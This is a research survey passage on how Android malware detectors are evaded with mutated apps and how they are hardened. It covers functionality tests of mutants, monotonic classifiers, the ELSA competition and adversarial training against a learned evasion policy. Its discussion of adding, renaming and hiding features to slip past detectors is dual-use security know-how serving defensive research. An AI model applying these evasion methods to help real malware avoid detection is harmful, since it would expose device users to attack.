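Detectors could be brittle because the training data contains artefacts, because static features record what an app contains instead of what it uses, or because the classifier lets a tester offset malicious features by adding benign ones. All three explanations could be true at once, but each calls for a different fix, and none of the attribution or sampling studies above varies all three causes separately.

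If dataset artefacts cause the brittleness, the features that help a tester evade detection should differ between datasets, and different classifiers trained on the same data should share weaknesses. The results for the Internet permission and the similar attributions of different classifiers fit these predictions. A direct test would train two copies of one detector on equally large sets of apps, one with benign and malicious apps matched by market and month and the other unmatched. The tester would then mutate the same malware and count the changes needed to evade each copy. If artefacts are the main cause, the copy trained on matched apps should take many more changes to evade. Otherwise, the two counts should be similar.

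Arp and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on classifiers that identify a program's author. Many programmers in the data had pasted their own template into every file, including code that the program never used. Removing the unused code from the test files cut accuracy by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level, so the classifiers had relied on code they largely didn't need. An Android version would repeat the evasion test after retraining to see whether robustness also improves.

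If detectors are fooled because they record only whether code is present, dead code should fool them as well as working code does, however carefully the training data is balanced. To test this, researchers could train one classifier on the calls an app contains and another on the calls it makes while running, then test both on two versions of each mutant, one in which the added harmless code runs and one in which it doesn't. If recording presence is the whole problem, the second classifier should detect both versions. If working harmless code still fools it, benign activity must be outweighing malicious activity in its score.

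Better features may not be enough, since even AppContext missed almost all the mutants with context copied from benign apps.

Some classifiers let a tester lower an app's malware score by adding features. If this is the cause of evasion, additions alone should be enough to evade a detector, even with matched training data and with features that record use. A tester can check this by retraining the detector on the same apps and features with negative weights forbidden. Additions can't fool the resulting monotonic classifier. If the tester can still evade it by renaming or hiding things, the detector also relied on incidental details as signs of malware. Berger and colleagues evaded MaMaDroid by moving code without adding any calls, so additions can't be the whole explanation for that detector's brittleness.

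A detector that forbids negative weights can't use evidence that an app is harmless, so it will have trouble clearing benign apps that have suspicious features. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* illustrates the problem with a benign app that can send text messages. The linear classifier wrongly flagged it because nearly all the app's influential features counted as malicious, while the random forest passed it because several features counted in its favour.

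The address of Google's store shows how the three causes can combine. The choice of markets gives it a strong negative weight, static extraction records it even if no code uses it, and the linear sum lets it cancel a sign of malware. Any of the three repairs would fix this case, so we can't tell from it which repair would help most in other cases.

### Useful clues and malware that adapts

A superficial feature can still identify malware. Arp and colleagues note that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another, depending on what the system is for, and they advise researchers to define that purpose in advance. The SmsWatcher component names, for example, don't indicate behaviour, but as long as the malware's developers reuse them, a detector that ignores them loses a correct verdict for no benefit.

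This defence works better for some features than others. A component name can identify a malware family wherever the app appears. A feature that separates Google's store from Chinese markets helps only where apps from both arrive in the same proportions as in the training data, so it is no use to a store screening its own submissions. The *Tesseract* results suggest that even good features stop being useful over time, so a detector built on them needs frequent retraining.

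The value of the clues depends on how many malware authors adapt to the detector, and Bostani's figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that his results after mutation apply to malware each detector had recognised, and that a share $p$ of all malware uses EvadeDroid's kind of disguise. Ordinary Drebin then detects $0.872(1-p)+0.872\times0.268\,p$ of the malware, and the grouped version detects $0.775(1-p)+0.775\times0.870\,p$. The two rates are equal at $p\approx0.18$, and below that share ordinary Drebin detects more malware, although it is more brittle. If the disguised samples come from testers with full access to the detector, the break-even share rises to about 48%, because the grouped version also misses most of those samples.

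## Whether the mutated apps still work, re-examined in 2026

An evasion rate that includes broken mutants makes a detector look more brittle than it is. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), most attacks on malware detectors still failed to preserve what the malware does, and testers had few ways to check because running every altered file in an isolated environment takes too long. *PAD* (2023), a paper on defending Android detectors, reports that researchers could deploy 89 of 100 sampled apps from one dataset and 86 of 100 from another on an emulator. Some apps failed the checks that Android makes on bytecode before running it.

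In June 2026, Scano, Soi and colleagues reported a more thorough check in *DroidBreaker*. They re-tested three earlier methods and compared them with their own new method, also called DroidBreaker. The earlier methods were the transplantation software of Pierazzi and colleagues, the query-based AdvDroidZero, and ADE, which Deqiang Li and Qianmu Li published in 2020. ADE both adds features to an app and hides existing ones.

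### Three levels of testing

Scano and colleagues tested each mutant at three levels, each more demanding than the one before.

| Level | The mutant passes if | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | It builds and installs | Any fault that appears only when the app runs |
| Execution log | It runs without a fatal error, and the log shows no sign that inserted code has run | A malicious act that silently stops happening |
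| API trace | Every monitored call seen in the original's run also appears in the mutant's | Changes in the order, number or content of the calls, and acts that neither app performed during the run |

The third level matters because malware often works in a background service. If that service stops sending stolen data, the screen may look the same and the log may show no error.

For the API trace, the researchers monitored calls to the parts of Android that handle data storage, networking and communication between components. Let $C(z)$ be the set of monitored calls that app $z$ makes while running. The mutant $z'$ passes if

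$$C(z)\subseteq C(z').$$

The comparison checks only that the mutant makes the calls the original made, so a mutant can make extra calls and still pass. It also does not check what the calls contain. A mutant of FakeInstaller that sent its text messages to the wrong number would pass, although its developers would no longer earn anything from it.

If the original app does nothing malicious during the run, the test can't show whether the mutant is still malicious. Each run lasted four minutes, and an afternoon run of that length would probably trigger neither of MoonSms's hidden messages.

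The test was better than earlier ones in other respects. The apps ran on a real phone, because some malware stays inactive when it detects an emulator and some apps lack the libraries to run on one. A program worked through each app's screens in a fixed order, so the original and the mutant received similar input, which random events don't guarantee.

Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier methods and found that none came with a comparison of API traces and nobody had released the code of a functionality test. Li and colleagues had reached the second level with 50 pairs of apps. Scano and colleagues were too harsh in crediting Yang and colleagues only with building and installing their mutants, because Yang's team also ran the mutants and compared logs. Meng and colleagues went further in one respect by collecting the stolen data, but they had written that malware themselves, and testers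 who start from real samples rarely control the server that receives the data.

### What the re-test found

The table shows how many mutants passed at each level. The researchers ran the smoke test on up to 100 mutants per method and the other two on a random 50.

| Method | Built and installed | No fatal error | Kept its API trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
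| Transplantation, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The first row is for mutants aimed at Drebin. The original transplantation code built no mutants against Sec-SVM. The 32 in the third row comes from the paper's table, but the paper's text gives 38, with no explanation for the difference. The functional rate of the repaired software is therefore either 64% or 76%.

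These results are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which Pierazzi and colleagues described generating "thousands of realistic and inconspicuous adversarial applications". Their software had finished without an error for 73% to 90% of samples, depending on the detector and setting. Scano and colleagues found that the software works only with certain versions of Android's build tools. They contacted its developers and tried several combinations before settling on one. Even then, two parts of the software were incompatible, so it could almost never insert the benign code. After they fixed this, every mutant installed, but Android blocked them all from running because the software had also added malformed classes. A second repair removed those classes.

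The 2020 team ran a start-up test on an emulator, which should have caught a fault that stops an app as it starts. Their mutants may therefore have worked with the software and Android version they used. The result of zero out of 50 shows that the released code, with one repair, doesn't produce working apps on a phone with Android 11. It is weaker evidence about the apps the 2020 team built.

The third row is more damaging to the method, because Pierazzi and colleagues had relied on the method's design to preserve the malware's behaviour. At least 12 of 50 mutants ran without errors but no longer made some of the original app's calls. Scano and colleagues attribute this to the always-false conditions around the added code, which can affect how the app runs even though the added code is never executed.

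Two runs of the same app can also differ by chance, and the researchers don't report comparing two runs of the same original. But chance can't explain most of the losses. The same procedure found a difference in only four of DroidBreaker's 50 mutants, so chance should cause roughly four failures in 50 at most.

ADE couldn't build any apps from the samples in the re-test, so the 8 of 50 comes from mutants its developers had released. Thirty of these crashed, often because ADE had renamed a component in one part of the app but not in another. Another 12 ran but lost some of their calls. On the smoke test alone, ADE would rank above AdvDroidZero, by 100% to 66%, but on the traces it ranks below, by 16% to 56%.

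### Correcting an evasion rate

The share of samples that both evade the detector and keep working is

$$E_{\text{working}} = E\times F,$$

where $E$ is the raw evasion rate and $F$ is the functional rate among the mutants that evaded. AdvDroidZero, for example, evaded Drebin with 84% of samples. With a functional rate of about 57%, the corrected rate is 0.84 × 0.57, or about 48%. (The paper's table gives 28 of 50, which is 56%, but its corrected rates fit 57% better. The 28 is an average over two datasets, so rounding may explain the gap.)

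Scano and colleagues applied this correction to four detectors and two datasets. The APG data had training apps from 2014 to 2017 and test malware from 2018, while the ELSA data had training apps from 2017 to 2019 and test malware from 2020 to 2022. The tester could see each detector's score and submit up to 40 versions of a sample.

| Detector and dataset | AdvDroidZero, raw | AdvDroidZero, corrected | DroidBreaker, raw | DroidBreaker, corrected |
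|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, APG | 84% | 48% | 94% | 86% |
| Sec-SVM, APG | 89% | 51% | 96% | 88% |
| APIGraph, APG | 70% | 40% | 95% | 87% |
| MaMaDroid, APG | 93% | 53% | 100% | 92% |
| Drebin, ELSA | 31% | 18% | 96% | 88% |
| Sec-SVM, ELSA | 33% | 19% | 95% | 87% |
| APIGraph, ELSA | 30% | 17% | 85% | 78% |

The corrected rates are estimates, because for each method the researchers applied the same average functional rate to every detector. Mutants that need more changes to evade a detector probably break more often, as the tool errors in the 2020 experiment suggested for Sec-SVM. If so, the correction is too small for detectors that are harder to evade and too large for the easier ones.

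It is also unclear how the correction treats the one-third of AdvDroidZero's mutants that failed the smoke test. The 50 mutants in the run-time tests probably came from those that had installed, since 42 of the 50 ran without a fatal error. If the raw evasion rate nevertheless includes files that could not be installed, $F$ should be 0.66 × 0.56, or 37%, and the correction reduces the 84% to 31%. If those files already count as failures, the corrected figure remains 48%.

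For AdvDroidZero, the choice of dataset mattered even more than the correction. Its raw rate against Drebin fell from 84% on the APG data to 31% on the ELSA data. The labels may partly explain the drop. An app counts as malware in the ELSA data only if more than ten VirusTotal scanners flag it, compared with more than four in the APG data, so the ELSA malware may be more blatant and harder to disguise. DroidBreaker's rate hardly changed, however, so the difference between the datasets hindered only AdvDroidZero, the weaker method.

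### Brittleness in apps that run

The DroidBreaker results rule out the possibility that Drebin and Sec-SVM only seemed brittle because testers had fed them broken apps, which a low functional rate could have meant. With full access to the detectors, the tester evaded both with all 100 samples, changing an average of 1.0 feature for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. Of the 50 mutants that the researchers ran, 46 kept their API traces.

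Every sample needs at least one change, so an average of 1.0 means that changing a single feature flipped the verdict on about 95 or more of the 100. Scano and colleagues also ran the feature-space attack of Demontis and colleagues on the same detectors. It needed the same number of changes, which is the smallest possible for a linear detector under the attack's rules. Building a real app therefore required no extra feature changes, which partly justifies the early tests on edited vectors.

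Drebin looks even more brittle here than in the tests by Demontis and colleagues, where it took two changes to lower its detection rate to 60%. Drift may be part of the reason. All the test malware was newer than the training apps, so many samples probably scored only slightly above the threshold. This version of Drebin also wasn't a very good detector to begin with. It caught 88% of the malware, but 27% of its alarms were false.

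The two methods differ even more if one counts altered components, such as permissions, API calls and web addresses, instead of features.

| Average per mutant | DroidBreaker | Repaired transplantation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed features, Drebin | 1.0 | 20.7 |
| Changed features, Sec-SVM | 6.2 | 26.6 |
| Altered components | 8.6 | 913.5 |
| Growth of the file | 0.17% | 23.87% |

Measured in features, transplantation makes a change about 4 times as large as DroidBreaker's for Sec-SVM and 21 times as large for Drebin. Measured in components, the change is 106 times as large. Most of what transplantation inserts does not affect the detector's input, because the detector used only 10,000 features and ignores repeats. The same insertions may clearly change the input of a detector that uses other features. Calling a change small therefore means little unless the tester states the unit, and a feature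 count describes the detector's input more than the app itself.

Part of the difference comes from the standards each team set. Scano and colleagues dropped two of the four constraints from 2020, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing. They argue that no learned detector includes a cleaning step, and that nobody has asked analysts whether transplanted code looks plausible. Both points are fair, but a tester who accepts fewer constraints can make smaller changes. They say others could harden DroidBreaker's changes against cleaning tools, but they don't report trying it.

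The small numbers also depend on full access to the detector. When the tester saw only scores, DroidBreaker altered an average of 337 components on the APG data and 328 on the ELSA data, about 40 times as many as with full access. AdvDroidZero altered 3,817 and 9,317. The high evasion rates in that setting show that an outsider can find a way to evade the detector within a few dozen queries, but not that a small change is enough, because the search could make up to 300 changes and didn't have to find the fewest.

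Scano and colleagues also submitted 100 samples to about 70 commercial scanners on VirusTotal, with ten queries per sample. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged an original and 13% flagged its mutant. Signing the unmodified originals with a new key lowered their detection rate from 27% to 22%, so about a third of the drop came from the new signature rather than from changes to the program's contents.

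### A comparison by a competitor

In the re-test, researchers compared three rival methods with their own, using a functionality test they had also designed. They knew their own software well and could adjust it until its mutants passed. They made some effort to be fair by repairing the transplantation code twice before reporting on it, but they did not repair ADE, which they said would have required rewriting much of it.

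The researchers also examined DroidBreaker's four failures and attributed none of them to its changes. Two apps broke when they were taken apart and rebuilt unaltered, and the monitoring software couldn't record all the calls in the other two. To their credit, the researchers still counted all four as failures. But rebuilding and monitoring must have caused some of the rivals' failures too, and they don't report how many.

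With only 50 apps per method, the margins of error are wide. The 95% range for 28 successes out of 50 is 42% to 69%, which puts AdvDroidZero's corrected rate against Drebin between 35% and 58%. For DroidBreaker's 46 successes, the range is 81% to 97%. That doesn't overlap with the range for 32 successes, 50% to 76%, but it overlaps slightly with the range for 38. The paper's table and text differ on which of those two counts is right for transplanted apps, which affects how sure one can be that DroidBreaker's mutants work more often. The gap between DroidBreaker and ADE is far too large to be due to chance, although they were tested on different apps.

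The samples were also easier to work with than malware in general. The researchers left out packed apps, whose code is compressed or encrypted until they run, and chose apps written for the phone's version of Android or a slightly older one. Mutated apps might work less often when the original malware resists being taken apart.

Four of the eight authors, including Biggio and Maiorca, had helped design Sec-SVM. They had no obvious interest in making it look weak, so their finding that about six changes defeat it deserves some extra trust.

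The re-test leaves several prominent results unchecked. *Android HIV*, BagAmmo and EAGLE are among the methods whose code isn't public. Scano and colleagues ran none of these methods' mutants and judged their functional rates to be high from their design alone. No independent team seems to have repeated the re-test by October 2026. Scano and colleagues say they have chosen to release their code, which would make repeating it easier.

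### The ELSA competition

In April 2025, the EU-funded research project ELSA (European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI) held a public competition for Android malware detectors at a conference, which offers another comparison of detectors on mutated apps. ELLIS's announcement, *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, lists three tracks, for edited feature vectors, edited programs and drift. The organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, wanted to compare detectors in a realistic setting. Sotgiu and Biggio also co-wrote *DroidBreaker*, so the contest isn't an independent check on it.

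*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the competition's rules and results. The paper's own detector, also called DeepTrust, won the track for edited vectors. It passes an app through a sequence of neural networks, one of which gives the final verdict. In the first two tracks, detectors could raise false alarms on at most 1% of 5,000 benign apps, and the organisers then mutated 1,250 malicious apps. An evolutionary search guided by the detector's score made up to 100 changes to each sample.

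| Detector | Unaltered malware detected | Detected after vector changes | Detected after program changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

C-PCT is a neural network that its developers update in stages, training each version to keep the correct verdicts of the last. Every detector did better against edited programs than against edited vectors, as expected, since the tester has to produce a file that builds. The difference was tiny for Drebin. Its evasion rate on edited programs works out to 95%, close to the 96% that DroidBreaker reached on the same data.

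The contest's mutants had to pass only the lowest level of testing. According to Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, the organisers' software tried each change and discarded those that damaged the file or caused build errors, which they say ensures that the mutants are functional. They don't mention running the apps. ADE's mutants all built and installed, but only 16% of them kept their traces. If the functional rate in the contest was between ADE's 16% and DroidBreaker's 92%, Drebin's corrected evasion rate could be anywhere from 15% to 87%.

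DeepTrust's result in the last column may overstate its robustness. It lost only 0.6 percentage points, or 8 of the 1,250 samples, although it lost three quarters of its detections to edited vectors. It was not an official entry in the program track. The search may have been poorly suited to attacking DeepTrust, since it follows the detector's score, which can come from a different network after each change. A tester who attacked the networks one by one might do much better, as BagAmmo did against MaMaDroid after weaker searches had partly failed.

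The detectors ranked differently in the drift track, which used three years of new apps and no mutants. Drebin, the detector that mutants fooled most easily, came first with an area under the F-measure curve of 0.79, ahead of DeepTrust with 0.78, Sec-SVM with 0.77 and C-PCT with 0.62.

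## Retraining detectors on mutants, 2017 to 2026

When a detector misses a mutant, the tester already knows that the mutant is malware, so developers can add it to the training data with the correct label and retrain the detector. Yang and colleagues did this once, with half of MRV's mutants, but a tester can make new mutants once the retrained detector catches the old ones. Adversarial training therefore alternates between making mutants to evade the current detector and retraining the detector on them.

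### The min-max objective

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, state the goal of adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Bigl[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L\bigl(f_\theta(x'),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the detector's adjustable parameters, such as its weights, and $D$ for the training data, which pairs each app $x$ with its correct label $y$. The loss $L$ grows as the detector's output moves away from the correct label, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that training allows.

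The inner maximization searches for the allowed version of each app that the detector, held fixed, gets most wrong. The outer minimization then adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce the average penalty on those versions. Each adjustment may change which version is worst, so training has to repeat both steps.

Suppose a malicious app scores 2.4 above a linear detector's threshold, and the three benign features that would lower its score most have weights of −1.5, −1.2 and −0.9. If retraining allows mutants with up to two added features, the worst mutant adds the first two and scores 0.3 below the threshold, so the detector labels it benign. Retraining might then change the −1.5 weight to −0.4. The best two additions now lower the score by only 2.1, and the detector still flags the app. But a tester who adds all three features lowers the score by 2.5 and evades detection, because retraining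 fixed the problem only for up to two additions.

The same limit applies to the kind of change. In the terms of Pierazzi and colleagues, if the available transformations include only additions, the detector gets no training on apps with renamed components or hidden calls. The search for the worst mutant is also imperfect. Let $\Delta_0(x)$ be the mutants that the search finds, and $\Delta_1(x)$ those available to a later tester who can make all the allowed changes and some others. Then

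$$\max_{\Delta_0(x)} L\ \le\ \max_{\Delta(x)} L\ \le\ \max_{\Delta_1(x)} L.$$

Training reduces the first quantity, whereas the detector's safety depends on the last.

### Training on edited vectors

Developers usually make their training mutants by editing feature vectors, because building apps for every round would take too long. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) tested whether retraining on edited vectors also protects detectors against edited programs. The retrained detectors did less well against edited programs, or failed against them completely. Retraining on programs edited by one method sometimes helped against programs edited by another.

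*PAD* attributes this gap to side-effect features, which appear in a rebuilt app but not in the vector that the tester planned. It lets the training search change features more freely, so that the search also covers vectors with side effects. It also pairs the detector's neural network with a second model that estimates how unusual an app's vector is. The system keeps the neural network's verdict unless that verdict is "benign" and the vector looks unusual. In that case, it returns "not sure" and leaves the app for further analysis. Some unaltered apps will also get this result.

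A tester now has to fool both models, so the inner search maximises

$$L(x')-\lambda\,\psi(x'),$$

where $\psi$ is the second model's measure of how unusual the vector is and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The designers made $\psi$ convex, or bowl-shaped. Subtracting enough of it from a smooth loss can leave a function with a single peak, so a search that always climbs won't get stuck on a lower one. This is the basis of the system's mathematical guarantees. They concern whether the search and the training converge, which is less than a guarantee that no mutant can get through.

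The designers compared the system with seven other defences on two Android datasets, using 13 attacks that didn't account for the second model and 18 that did. On unaltered apps, the defence lowered accuracy by less than 2.16%. Accuracy was at least 81.18% under 30 attacks on the Drebin dataset and at least 83.45% under 27 attacks on Malscan. These figures aren't directly comparable with evasion rates from other studies, since a mutant labelled "not sure" has neither passed as benign nor raised an alarm.

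*PAD* names one exception, a simple attack called mimicry. The tester picks several benign apps, modifies the malware to resemble each one, and keeps whichever version evades the detector. This attack pushed accuracy below the stated minimums with 30 benign apps on Drebin's data and with 10 on Malscan. The tester doesn't need to know the model's parameters, only to be able to submit samples. The search used in training had full access to the model, yet the retrained detector still had this weakness. This is a reason to test a retrained detector with methods unlike the one that produced its training mutants.

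Developers can also combine several kinds of feature, so that a mutant must get past all of them. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes an entry in a Windows malware competition that joined a classifier trained on a broad set of file properties, a monotonic model, and a set of signatures for well-known malware families. The signatures improved detection only slightly, but served as a backup. Combining detectors doesn't protect them by itself, as Shu and Yan showed when they evaded four Android detectors by attacking them one after another. But the monotonic model in the competition entry also protects against additions, without any training on mutants.

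### Monotonic classifiers

In a monotonic classifier, if $x\le x'$ in every position, then $f(x)\le f(x')$. Adding features to a detected app therefore can't hide it, even if the classifier's developers never considered those additions.

Forbidding negative weights is enough for a linear detector, but a neural network needs restrictions throughout. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) showed this in *More Is Never Less*, using the network of Grosse and colleagues. When they restricted only its output layer, transplanted code still evaded the network every time, because added features could lower the values reaching that layer.

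The features must be monotonic too. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives the example of a feature that measures one byte's share of a file, which a tester can lower by adding strings made of other bytes. Extra calls similarly dilute MaMaDroid's transition probabilities, so a monotonic classifier that used them would give no guarantee.

Monotonicity reduces detection because no feature can lower an app's malware score. Suppose a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, plus some others. A monotonic detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. According to Herzog and colleagues, this affects 32% of the malware in their data when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses every feature string.

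The well-known 13% loss in detection comes from a Windows detector by Incer and colleagues. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that their condition applies to benign files as well as malicious ones, so adding anything to a harmless program makes it look more malicious. It proposes protecting only malicious PDFs against insertions. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that any robust classifier can take the form of a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. A large loss is therefore avoidable in principle, but developers have to find the right features.

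Herzog and colleagues tried to do this with MalSets. It converts each feature string into a list of numbers with a general text encoder, so it can also read names that first appeared after training. A small network $\phi$ turns each list into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value found among the app's features, then adds up those values with non-negative weights:

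$$f(S)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j\,\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0.$$

$S$ is the set of strings in the app. Suppose one suspicious string has a value of 0.9 at some position, and a tester adds three harmless strings, each with a value of −0.4 there. A detector that sums the values gets −0.3, whereas MalSets still gets 0.9. The harmless strings can't cancel the suspicious one in MalSets, even with no restriction on $\phi$.

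They tested it on Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 apps that appeared in Google's store from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. The detectors trained on apps from 2021, then updated every month with correct labels for the 400 apps whose classifications were least certain. This method, called active learning, imitates an analyst who can check only a few apps. The table gives F-measures for unaltered apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and the evasion rate for a tester with full access who could add up to 100 pieces of benign code. The tester evaded none of the monotonic versions.

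| Detector | F-measure, ordinary | F-measure, monotonic | Evasion rate, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.305 | 0.236 | 100% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 100% |
| Network of Grosse and colleagues | 0.375 | 0.131 | 100% |
| MalSets | 0.481 | 0.384 | 96.5% |

Herzog and colleagues say that MalSets gives up the least performance for its security. That is true in relative terms, since MalSets loses 20% of its F-measure and Drebin loses 23%, but in absolute terms MalSets loses more, 0.097 against 0.069. The more useful result is that the monotonic version of MalSets does about as well as the ordinary network in the third row, so a developer who switched to it from that network would lose little on unaltered apps. DRMD was the best of the existing detectors they tested, scoring 0.436, but transplanted code evaded it every time.

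The mathematics guarantees a zero evasion rate for any list of additions. The researchers added precomputed features to vectors, so the test didn't check whether a rebuilt app keeps all the features of the original. If the rebuilding software drops a feature, the guarantee no longer applies.

A tester can still remove, rename or hide features, and monotonicity doesn't help because every removal lowers the detector's score or leaves it unchanged. Herzog and colleagues leave such changes out of their test. They call removing malicious features without damaging the malware an open problem, although elsewhere they describe removal and obfuscation as feasible and cite *DroidBreaker*. A tester who can influence the training data could also add suspicious features to its benign apps, which could teach a monotonic detector to ignore those features.

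### A policy that learns to evade

McFadden and colleagues tried to produce better training mutants by first building a better attack, REPLICANT. Most earlier Android methods start a new search for each malware sample. REPLICANT instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train a policy that works on many samples. Given the app's current features, the policy either adds another piece of benign code or submits the app to the detector. It receives a large reward for evasion and a small penalty for every addition and every failed submission.

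The researchers trained the policy on a substitute detector and then tested it against the target detector, which returns only labels. They used seven detectors: Drebin's linear classifier, Sec-SVM, a random forest, the network of Grosse and colleagues, and three newer neural detectors called RAMDA, HCC and DRMD. They trained each detector on three feature sets: Drebin's, with 10,000 features, APIGraph's, with 11,912, and RAMDA's, with 379. The substitute and the target could differ in classifier, feature set and training year, which gave 1,764 pairings.

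The apps came from Hypercube. The test malware was from the year after the target's training data, and the researchers kept only samples that every detector recognised. The tester could submit up to 20 versions of each sample. The table gives average evasion rates for pairings in which the substitute had the same design, features and training year as the target, and for all pairings.

| Method | Matching substitute | All pairings |
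|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| Greedy transplantation (Pierazzi and colleagues) | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% |

Adding benign code at random (last row) evaded the detectors 59.4% of the time, so most of REPLICANT's 78.8% success rate comes from the detectors' weakness to added code in general. Learning contributed another 19 points and reduced the average number of queries from 10.4 to 7.4. EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero, two older methods, also had to work under unfamiliar conditions in this test, using the substitute's scores because the target returned only labels.

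The learned policy transferred to the target better than the mutants did. When the researchers made mutants that fooled the substitute and submitted them unchanged to the target, only 43.3% evaded it. The policy had a 73.0% success rate even when the substitute differed from the target in classifier, features and training year.

The comparison also shows that RAMDA's apparent resistance to mutants came mostly from a search method poorly suited to attacking it. Herzog and colleagues found that greedy transplantation with full access evaded RAMDA only 64.4% of the time, against at least 95.7% for every other detector without a monotonic design. In the matching-substitute test, the greedy method evaded RAMDA 64.5% of the time, but REPLICANT evaded it 99.9% of the time.

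### Retraining on REPLICANT's mutants

For adversarial training, McFadden and colleagues gave the policy full access to the detector, since developers have that access to their own product. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new policy against the current detector, collected every evasive mutant the policy produced while learning, and retrained the detector with those mutants added. For comparison, they hardened another copy of each detector with mutants from the greedy method. All these detectors used Drebin's features.

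The table shows the evasion rates after the last round, for malware from the two years after training. Each detector was tested against both methods, which had full access to it.

| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, tested with REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, tested with greedy | Trained on greedy, tested with REPLICANT | Trained on greedy, tested with greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
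| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| Network of Grosse and colleagues | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Average | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Without retraining, a policy with full access evaded the detectors almost every time. Training on REPLICANT's mutants brought the average evasion rate below 17% for both methods, although greedy transplantation still evaded HCC about half the time. The 78.8% from the previous test is not the baseline for these results, because it comes from testers who saw only labels and includes all three feature sets.

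The protection a detector gains from retraining depends on which mutants it is trained on. After training on greedy mutants, the random forest and DRMD both seemed well protected when tested with the greedy method again, but REPLICANT evaded them about 80% of the time. The greedy search always picks the most effective addition, so its mutants resemble one another and a detector can learn to recognise them. A policy that is still learning tries many combinations. McFadden and colleagues credit this variety for the broader protection gained by training on the policy's mutants. Their explanation is plausible, but the two procedures also differed in other ways.

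Retraining made the detectors somewhat worse on unaltered apps at first. Adding REPLICANT's mutants to the training data lowered the average F-measure for the first month after training from 0.804 to 0.748, and adding greedy ones lowered it to 0.773. Sec-SVM lost the most, from 0.787 to 0.608 with REPLICANT's mutants, while the random forest lost only 0.015. Over three years, the average was slightly higher with REPLICANT's mutants than without them, 0.295 against 0.267, but both are poor.

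### Protection against unfamiliar code

The low evasion rates applied to a tester who used the same pieces of benign code that the developers had used for training. To test the detectors against other pieces, McFadden and colleagues hardened them with half of the pieces and then gave the tester more and more of the other half. REPLICANT's evasion rate against detectors trained on its own mutants rose from 8.7% when the tester had only the half used in training to 91.3% when the tester had all the pieces. For detectors trained on greedy mutants, the rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

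This is the most important limit on the earlier result. The withheld pieces were the same kind of change as the training pieces, since both were benign code transplanted from other apps. The detectors had learned to discount the features that the training pieces added, but not benign code in general. A tester who collects code from apps that the developers didn't use could therefore undo most of the protection. Retraining on the new pieces should restore some of it, but the developers would first have to find them.

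Monotonic detectors don't have this problem, because their guarantee covers every addition. Adversarial training can in principle also cover removals and renamed components, if developers include them among the training mutants. Because the methods have different gaps, developers might benefit from combining them, for instance by training a monotonic detector on mutants with features removed. Neither McFadden and colleagues nor Herzog and colleagues tested that combination.

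### Updating and robustness

Developers also have to retrain detectors to keep up with drift, and this can undo the effect of adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues compared five versions of the detectors over the three years after training. The versions listed in the table as updated received 400 labelled apps each month.

| Version | F-measure over time | Evasion with full-access policy | Evasion with label-only policy |
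|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Training on mutants | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Training on mutants, then monthly updates | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Training on mutants, with new mutants in every update | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly updates nearly doubled the F-measure but hardly reduced evasion, while training on mutants greatly reduced evasion but hardly improved the F-measure. When the researchers updated a hardened detector with ordinary apps alone, its evasion rate rose from almost nothing to about 20%. The new benign apps probably led the detector to treat certain features as signs of harmlessness again, with nothing in the updates to counter this. Adding mutants of each month's malware to the update prevented nearly all of the increase.

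The lowest evasion rates here understate what a determined tester could do. Each policy learned only during the original training period and didn't adapt as the detector changed. The earlier table shows that REPLICANT evaded the hardened detectors 9.9% of the time over two years, not 0.1%. The experiment does support the more modest claim that ordinary updates can make an old attack work again, which is probably safe.

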